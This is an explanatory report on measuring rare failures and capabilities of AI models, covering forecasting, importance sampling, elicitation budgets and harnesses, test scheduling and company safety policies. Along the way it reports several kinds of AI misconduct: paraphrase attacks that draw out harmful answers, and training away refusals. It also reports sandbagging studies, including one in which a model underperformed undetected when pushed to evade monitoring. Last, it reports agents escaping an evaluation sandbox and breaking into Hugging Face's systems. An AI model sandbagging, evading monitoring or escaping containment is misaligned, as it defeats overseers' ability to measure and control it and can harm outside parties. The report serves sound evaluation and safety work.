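To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the model's probability of writing one fixed sentence of instructions, or one keyword in it, which takes a single calculation per query. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores and extrapolated from it,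 which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normally distributed.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk (all test sizes) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

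An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

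The direction of the errors is more reassuring. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the more cautious error.

In a smaller experiment with real answers, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a substance-specific keyword. The average error in the worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues report that the method can predict undesirable behaviours in deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. A deployment with billions of queries would require extrapolating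 much further.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names two conditions for accurate forecasts. The line must stay nearly straight up to the size of the deployment, which it doesn't for several common distributions. The test must also include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. Chatbot B from the first section, which complies every time with one prompt in 10,000 and never with the rest, fails both conditions. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss the bad prompts, in which case every elicitation probability is zero and there is no line to fit. If the other prompts had small probabilities instead of zero, the result could be worse, because the line would fit well and the forecast would be far too low.

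### Sampling where the failures are

Another approach is to test more often where failures are likely and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to a chatbot concerns explosives, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 10% of those and to nothing else. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so a random sample of 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of containing a failure.

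With stratified sampling, the evaluator draws 500 requests about explosives and 500 others. The first group should produce about 50 failures, or 10%. Multiplying that rate by the group's true share of traffic gives the correct overall failure rate, 10% × 0.0001 = 0.001%, with a standard error of about 13% of its value. A simple random sample would need about 5.6 million requests for the same precision.

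Those 5.6 million requests would also contain useful evidence about the rest of the traffic. The 500 clean requests on other subjects only give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate there, which is 600 times the rate that the evaluator has measured precisely. Stratified sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the total only if the evaluator has other reasons to think that failures are confined to the chosen group. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a way for deployment simulation to reach rarer failures.

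Importance sampling applies the same correction to each observation. The evaluator draws from a distribution q in which failures are common, instead of the real distribution p, and weights each failure by how likely it was under p relative to q:

failure rate = average of [p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x is a failure, otherwise 0)]

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a single query, the computationally heavy step in the forecasting method, by sampling from an unsafe copy of the model. They make the copy by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it away from refusing, so it produces harmful answers much more often. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.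 About 500 answers from the copy were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

They also showed how much a single answer per query can hide. Five small open models answered the 313 StrongREJECT requests, first once each by always choosing the most likely next word or word fragment, and then 10,000 times each with normal randomness. These are the shares of requests with at least one harmful answer:

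| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The repeated-trials formula also applies to the grader's mistakes. A language model judged these answers, and if it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of safe requests would have at least one "harmful" answer. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge made this mistake less often on their answers, but at this scale an evaluator should read the flagged answers before drawing conclusions from the totals.

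Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, sampled inputs instead of outputs. They estimated how often random text of a certain type would make very small models choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) as the next output. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured using about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, in most cases too few for random sampling to find even one input that produced the token.

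The importance sampling methods gave the best estimates. They used the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output, to shift sampling towards inputs more likely to produce the chosen token. A second approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail, so it didn't need to find any input that produced the token. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

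Importance sampling can only weight failures that it finds. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer the overestimate, while one with a small budget for follow-up tests may not.

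Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of likelier steps. To estimate the chance of an answer longer than 10,000 words, for example, an evaluator might first find the length that a tenth of answers exceed. The evaluator then generates variations on the prompts that produced those answers, finds the length that a tenth of the new answers exceed, and repeats the process. If it takes six steps to reach 10,000 words, the estimated probability is (1/10)^6, or one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

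Splitting needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, as length does. Harmfulness may not, since an answer containing half of a working recipe may not be halfway to a harmful one. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts by a mathematical procedure based on another model's vocabulary, and their estimates varied greatly depending on which model they used for this. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

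For some narrow tasks, these techniques are already precise enough to distinguish between models that look identical on a benchmark. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate failure rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, some failed 2.4 times as often as others.

### Attackers, new users and failures nobody grades

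Every estimate so far assumes that the queries in use come from the distribution the evaluator sampled or specified. But an attacker who gets a refusal will rephrase the request and try again. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the most effective paraphrase it was 19%, so someone who happened on that wording would need about five attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

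An evaluator who knows how the attackers work can sample from the attack itself, for example by running a known jailbreaking program many times and forecasting from the results. The forecast then covers that program, but not new attacks invented in response to the model's defences. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who don't adapt.

Ordinary changes in traffic are easier to allow for. If no kind of request becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test, and the model handles each kind as before, the overall failure rate can't rise more than fivefold. The bound from 1,000 clean tests would then rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. This argument fails for requests that were absent from the old traffic, such as those that arrive when a developer connects the model to a new tool, because multiplying their old share of zero by any number still gives zero.

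Wu and Hilton propose testing on a distribution broad enough to include any input that could occur in deployment, even if each has a tiny probability. Failures then become much rarer in the test than in use. If realistic inputs make up one-millionth of the broad distribution, a failure that affects 1% of them will appear about once in 100 million samples, so the evaluator needs a reliable method for estimating very small probabilities. Current methods have been accurate for probabilities that small only on single-token outputs from very small models.

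No sampling method can count a failure that the grader doesn't recognise. If a grader catches only half of the harmful answers, a clean test of 1,000 gives a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it catches none of some type, the test gives no bound for that type. Importance sampling is especially vulnerable because the evaluator builds the unsafe copy to produce a known kind of failure. Making a model less likely to refuse will bring out dangerous instructions but may not bring out subtle sabotage of a user's code. OpenAI's audit is the only method here that looks for unlisted types of failure, and it depends on perfect recall.

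### Searching for a failure directly

An evaluator can try to cause a failure by optimising prompts until the model misbehaves, instead of estimating how rare the failure is. A single success proves that the failure is possible, and the developer can train the model against the prompt that caused it. This works even for failures far too rare to appear in any random sample.

An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. After 10,000 optimised prompts without a failure, the evaluator can't apply the rule of three, because the prompts were neither independent nor drawn from real traffic. The search may also have failed because failing inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. No search will find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that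 code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

The two approaches can share their data. Any search method can serve as the sampling distribution for importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate the weights. Forecasts can also guide a search. Jones and colleagues simulated a tester with a fixed budget who could generate attacks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or generate many more with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using forecasts from small trials, the tester chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% when always choosing the model that was more often better. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

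A search and a forecast can give very different numbers without contradicting each other. Suppose a search finds a prompt that works 90% of the time on the model in the worked example, where the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was 13%. Extending the fitted line to 90% gives a frequency of about one such prompt in 2 trillion queries, so probably no user would type one by chance. But if the person who found the prompt posts it online, its frequency will depend on how many people copy it, and the forecast will no longer apply.

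## Elicitation: how hard the model was pushed

An unsuccessful test of a capability, like an unsuccessful search for failures, proves little. If a model can't break into a simulated network, the evaluator knows only that it failed with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. Someone else may succeed with the same model next month. Evaluators therefore usually treat a score as a lower bound on capability.

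### Why the true figure is usually higher

Since a claim about capability needs a stated limit on effort, we can define capability like this:

capability = the highest success rate across all settings within the effort limit

An evaluator can vary the prompt, the tools and scaffold, the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts), the token budget, the number of attempts, and any further training. Four options for each would give 4,096 combinations, so every evaluator tries only a small sample. The best combination in that sample can't outperform the best of all possible combinations.

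Further training matters because a model that refuses harmful requests may still be able to fulfill them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, notes that a jailbreak discovered later could expose such a capability. Evaluators can train the refusals away before testing the model. Doing so also helps them see what someone could do with a stolen copy.

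A score can also be too high to be a useful lower bound. This happens when a model cheats, remembers leaked answers, or gets help from the test that users won't have. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers let models submit answers to Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly. This raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when the software told the models whether each answer was right, which is feedback that a scientist with an open question doesn't have.

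Chance can inflate the best result too. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts that each have a true success rate of 50%, and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest score will be about 59% on average. Running the top-scoring prompt again on new items would remove this inflation.

### One success or every success

The number of attempts is the easiest setting to analyse. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. If a model has made n runs and c of them succeeded, the unbiased estimate is:

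pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only failures.

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in 3 of its first 10 attempts, so its pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 21 include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

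Putting the measured success rate into the repeated-trials formula underestimates, on average, the chance of at least one success in five attempts. For a measured rate of 30%, the formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. The underestimate happens because the estimated risk of five failures rises more when chance makes the measured rate too low than it falls when chance makes the rate too high by the same amount.

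The chance that all k attempts succeed has a matching estimate, C(c, k) / C(n, k):

| Attempts, k | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows why n should be much larger than k. Only seven of these runs failed, so any eight of them must include a success. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for the single-run rate is roughly 11% to 60%, which corresponds to a pass@5 of 43% to 99%.

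Some hazards need only one success. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can test each of a model's suggestions on a private copy and use the first one that works. Pass@k is the right measure in such cases, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker can make.

Other hazards depend on reliability. If an AI agent has a 99% chance of escaping detection on any one day, its chance of going undetected for 100 days is only 37%. Reporting pass@k for this agent would greatly exaggerate the danger.

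Attacks on live networks fall somewhere in between. In AISI's undefended simulations, models face no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. On a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff and spoil the next four, so the 92% could be far too high.

Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. A person who gets five answers, one of them right, may not know which to trust. In the AISI experiments, models received credit for the best answer they submitted in a run. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

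### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The main difference was the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation grows long, it uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning efforts, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%, but the full results show that this hardly matters:

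| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Tests with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000. An evaluator who saw only the Standard results would reasonably conclude that reasoning effort matters most, and would spend more money on increasing it instead of changing the harness.

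OpenAI had made a similar discovery in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens.

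OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products use them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair. Both have a point, but a shared harness can handicap a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning while leaving another model unaffected.

The 99.9% score is the better evidence of what Astra can do. The adapter gives the model no information about the games that it hadn't already seen or worked out, so the successes are its own. The Standard score measures something narrower, how well a model plays when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with fully general abilities should be able to do that too, and now publishes both scores.

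Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use it, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92. That is still a large improvement, but the difference in harness accounts for two-fifths of the original gap.

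### More tokens, more successful attacks

The best evidence on token budgets comes from cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes experiments with the security company Irregular in which models could use far more tokens than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

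The Last Ones attack needs even more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model's time horizon look shorter than it is. For the best models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure is probably extrapolated beyond the tasks AISI tested.

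The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI still uses the lower limit for its long-running trend because it makes models from different years comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. These are good reasons to use the lower budget for tracking a trend, but not for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

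Extra tokens help much less on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares results at the usual budgets with results at larger ones, averaged over six models. The last column below divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
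| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Per doubling of its budget, TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, gains nearly as much as the advanced mathematics problems of FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath estimate rests on only 12 problems. TerminalBench's total gain looks small only because its budget rose by just over a third. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

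An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens among ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. On The Last Ones, a more extreme case, AISI would have recorded ten failures if it had divided 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million.

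### When to stop

More elicitation effort may always reveal a little more capability, so an evaluator needs a reason to stop. One option is to match the effort to the resources of a plausible misuser. According to METR, Anthropic's policy in December 2025 required tests with the resources of realistic attackers, including scaffolds, expert prompts and further training. Microsoft's policy similarly tied the effort to the resources available to the people in its threat scenarios, and Meta's allowed for such people's costs.

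The case for limiting elicitation effort is that "capability" has little meaning without a limit. With unlimited effort, an evaluator could train a model on thousands of worked solutions until it passed, and the result would reflect the solutions more than the original model. A developer who relied on that result would restrict the model because of an attack that nobody could carry out.

The opposing view is that a test using today's methods goes out of date almost immediately, so developers should add a safety margin. OpenAI's policy calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Users will try far more prompts and tools than the evaluators did, and tokens will get cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to that of realistic attackers and leaving room for better techniques. OpenAI likewise tries to imitate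 attackers before it treats the result as a lower bound. The disagreement is therefore about whether testing with attackers' present resources is enough, and how large any margin should be.

Token prices weaken the case for small budgets even for present-day attackers alone. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, so a lone amateur could afford ten of them. An evaluator pays much more because it has to run a whole suite, and 100 tasks with ten runs each would cost about $10,000. A developer that cuts the budget per run to save money may test with fewer resources than the weakest attacker in its own threat scenarios has.

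The size of the margin is harder to settle. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attacks at the largest budget an attacker can afford, and gains 4 points with each doubling. If the price of tokens then falls by three-quarters, the same money will buy two more doublings, and the forecast rises to 28%. But this forecast accounts only for cheaper tokens. Changing the harness raised Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points, which nobody could have predicted by fitting a smooth curve to the Standard results.

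When a new model is only slightly better than the last, Frontier Model Forum suggests using earlier assessments to estimate the likely gains. For a bigger advance, it recommends more experiments. AISI's results support this caution, since a margin based on older models will be too small if newer ones gain more from the same tokens. The margin matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw them when someone builds a better scaffold.

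Evaluators could also stop when the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which extra tokens no longer let models solve harder tasks. But a plateau in one setting doesn't rule out gains from another. HealthBench scores barely changed with more tokens, yet letting models resubmit their answers raised the share of good answers by 14 points.

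Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model succeeds in 10% of $1 runs, 30% of $2 runs and 36% of $4 runs, a success costs $10, $6.67 and $11.11 respectively. An attacker who wants many cheap successes would choose the $2 runs, but one with a single valuable target might pay for the $4 runs. An evaluator looking for the model's maximum performance therefore can't safely stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success.

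### If the model holds back

All these methods assume that the model is trying. If a model recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, the lower bound would still be true but almost useless. More tokens and attempts might not raise the score, and the resulting plateau would look like a real limit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models, while prompting was unreliable. But the same training sometimes improved the normal models too, so it is more useful for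 restoring performance than for detecting sandbagging. Performance might also be harder to restore in a model that sandbagged without being trained to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, which is evidence that it can sandbag but not that it does so unprompted.

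## When to test and how often

Even a thorough evaluation describes a model only as it was at the time of the test. A model goes through many checkpoints during training, and employees may use it inside the company before its release. After release, the developer will update it and connect it to new tools. Test dates are a sample from this whole period of development and use, and the sample is seldom random because developers usually test most thoroughly just before release.

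The effect of a gap between tests depends on how long a hazard lasts. If a training run produces a dangerous tendency that disappears after two weeks, tests 13 weeks apart have a 15% chance of falling within those two weeks. A lasting capability will still be there at the next test, but evaluators will discover it on average six or seven weeks after it appears. Rates of misbehaviour can also vary from week to week, so the rate measured on a single date may not be typical.

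### Clocks, computing power and events

Developers can schedule tests by the calendar, by the growth in computing power, or by events such as a release.

A calendar trigger sets a maximum time between tests. It covers improvements from any source, including better prompts that outsiders invent. But if a model improves sharply the day after a test, it will go unexamined until the next one, and retesting a model that hasn't changed wastes testing time.

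A compute-based trigger usually relies on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which both triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, the same increase would take 3.8 months, so tests would automatically become more frequent. However, a compute trigger misses improvements that need no training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 36 points with a different harness, although its effective compute didn't change.

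An event-based trigger starts a test when something happens, such as a release, a new tool or an incident. Tests then take place when the risk has probably changed, but somebody has to notice the event and judge it important. Small updates can also add up, even though none of them may seem to justify a new test. Ten updates that each improve a model by 10% make it 2.6 times as capable. A developer can catch this by comparing each version with the last one it tested in full, not with the previous update.

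### How far a model can move between tests

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(t/d)

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 89 days | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |

All three doubling times are for METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling time of about seven months, using models released since 2019. METR's January 2026 update gave 89 days for models released since 2024. In May, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

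Most of the difference between estimates of the doubling time comes from the choice of period. In METR's January data, the doubling time was about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A long series averages recent growth with slower growth in earlier years. A short series is more up to date, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual result can change the trend.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. On METR's original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of a 2023 version of GPT-4, or about four doublings. On the revised suite it was 59 times as long, or almost six. The models and their release dates are the same, so the doubling time between them is about a third shorter on the revised suite. METR's later correction to its curve lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the fastest rate. AISI's figure also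 uses a different success rate, and its cyber tests showed that the token budget affects the trend.

A developer should probably plan for one of the faster rates. If it assumes seven months and the true figure is four, a model may pass a danger threshold well before the next test. Assuming too fast a rate leads only to some unnecessary testing. Still, these figures mostly describe software tasks, and the skills needed for a biological attack may improve at a different pace or in sudden jumps.

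The growth formula also determines how early a developer must react. Safeguards take time to build, so the relevant period is the test interval t plus the response time r:

alert level = danger threshold / 2^((t + r)/d)

Suppose a company decides that a model with a 40-hour time horizon needs stronger safeguards. The company tests every six months and would need two months to build the safeguards. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the company must start building when a test shows a horizon of 18 hours. This alert level falls to 10 hours with a four-month doubling time and to 6 hours with an 89-day doubling time. A company willing to halt development and use while it builds the safeguards can leave the two months out of the calculation, which raises the alert level from 10 hours to 14 in the four-month case.

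This calculation assumes that each test result is exact. The upper bound of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 5.5 times METR's estimate. A time horizon that doubles every four months takes almost ten months to grow that much. Building enough hard tasks to measure such a model properly would do more for safety than testing it monthly instead of every six months.

### The rules and their legal force

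In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve companies' safety policies had rules on when or how often to run evaluations. Since then, Anthropic has replaced its fixed triggers for testing with deadlines for reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model qualified if it had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The executive responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

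Until October 2024, Anthropic's interval between rounds of evaluations was three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late and that the delay improved the elicitation. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

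Whether testing sooner is worth the loss of thoroughness depends on how much a rushed test misses. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold during an extra three months of waiting. A rushed test would have to understate the model's capability by about 40% to cause an equally large error. Errors of that size do occur. For example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A developer can limit both problems by running cheap automated tests every month and a thorough assessment every six months.

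Anthropic's first policy also required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company later admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement for informal estimates of future progress.

Under the current policy, version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all released models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

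A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so it can be seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. At a four-month doubling time, capability could grow 3.4-fold in those seven months. The separate analyses should fill much of this gap. But their 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model acquires the capability, so testing an internal model late also delays the deadline.

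Google's first framework, published in 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, ties testing mainly to events. Google conducts a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk deployments such as giving access to a few trusted testers. After later rounds of training, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable than the last one it fully assessed. It repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

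Google also sets "alert thresholds", the same idea as the alert level calculated above, to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety margin too small, but the framework gives no figure for the margin, so outsiders can't judge whether it is large enough. Google also examines checkpoints during development, but the full assessment isn't due until external deployment, and employees may already be using the model by then.

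OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests before deployment and during development. It uses automated tests to keep pace with frequent releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. If it reaches "Critical", it needs them during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

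OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model can advance to the next.

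Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the EU market. They also agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things. They must update their report on a model if new facts seriously undermine its conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

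Few of these intervals are legally binding in themselves. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments". Signing the EU Code is also voluntary. However, the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, and following the Code is one way to show that they comply.

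California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company's promise about test dates can become a legal duty. But companies have considerable control over which promises they include. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. The California law does set one interval for internal use, requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

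### Hazards before release

Three events at OpenAI in 2026 show why the months before release matter. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in happened during a test, so a test at release could not have prevented it. Testing more often might have created more opportunities for an escape.

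OpenAI's main failure was that it didn't watch the evaluation closely enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on what it considered riskiest, its internal deployments and most advanced training runs.

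After the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

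The second event was on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and paused a significant number of internal workloads until they met stricter security standards. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, almost four weeks later. If OpenAI had waited until then to assess the model, Astra would have run inside the company for those weeks without the extra controls.

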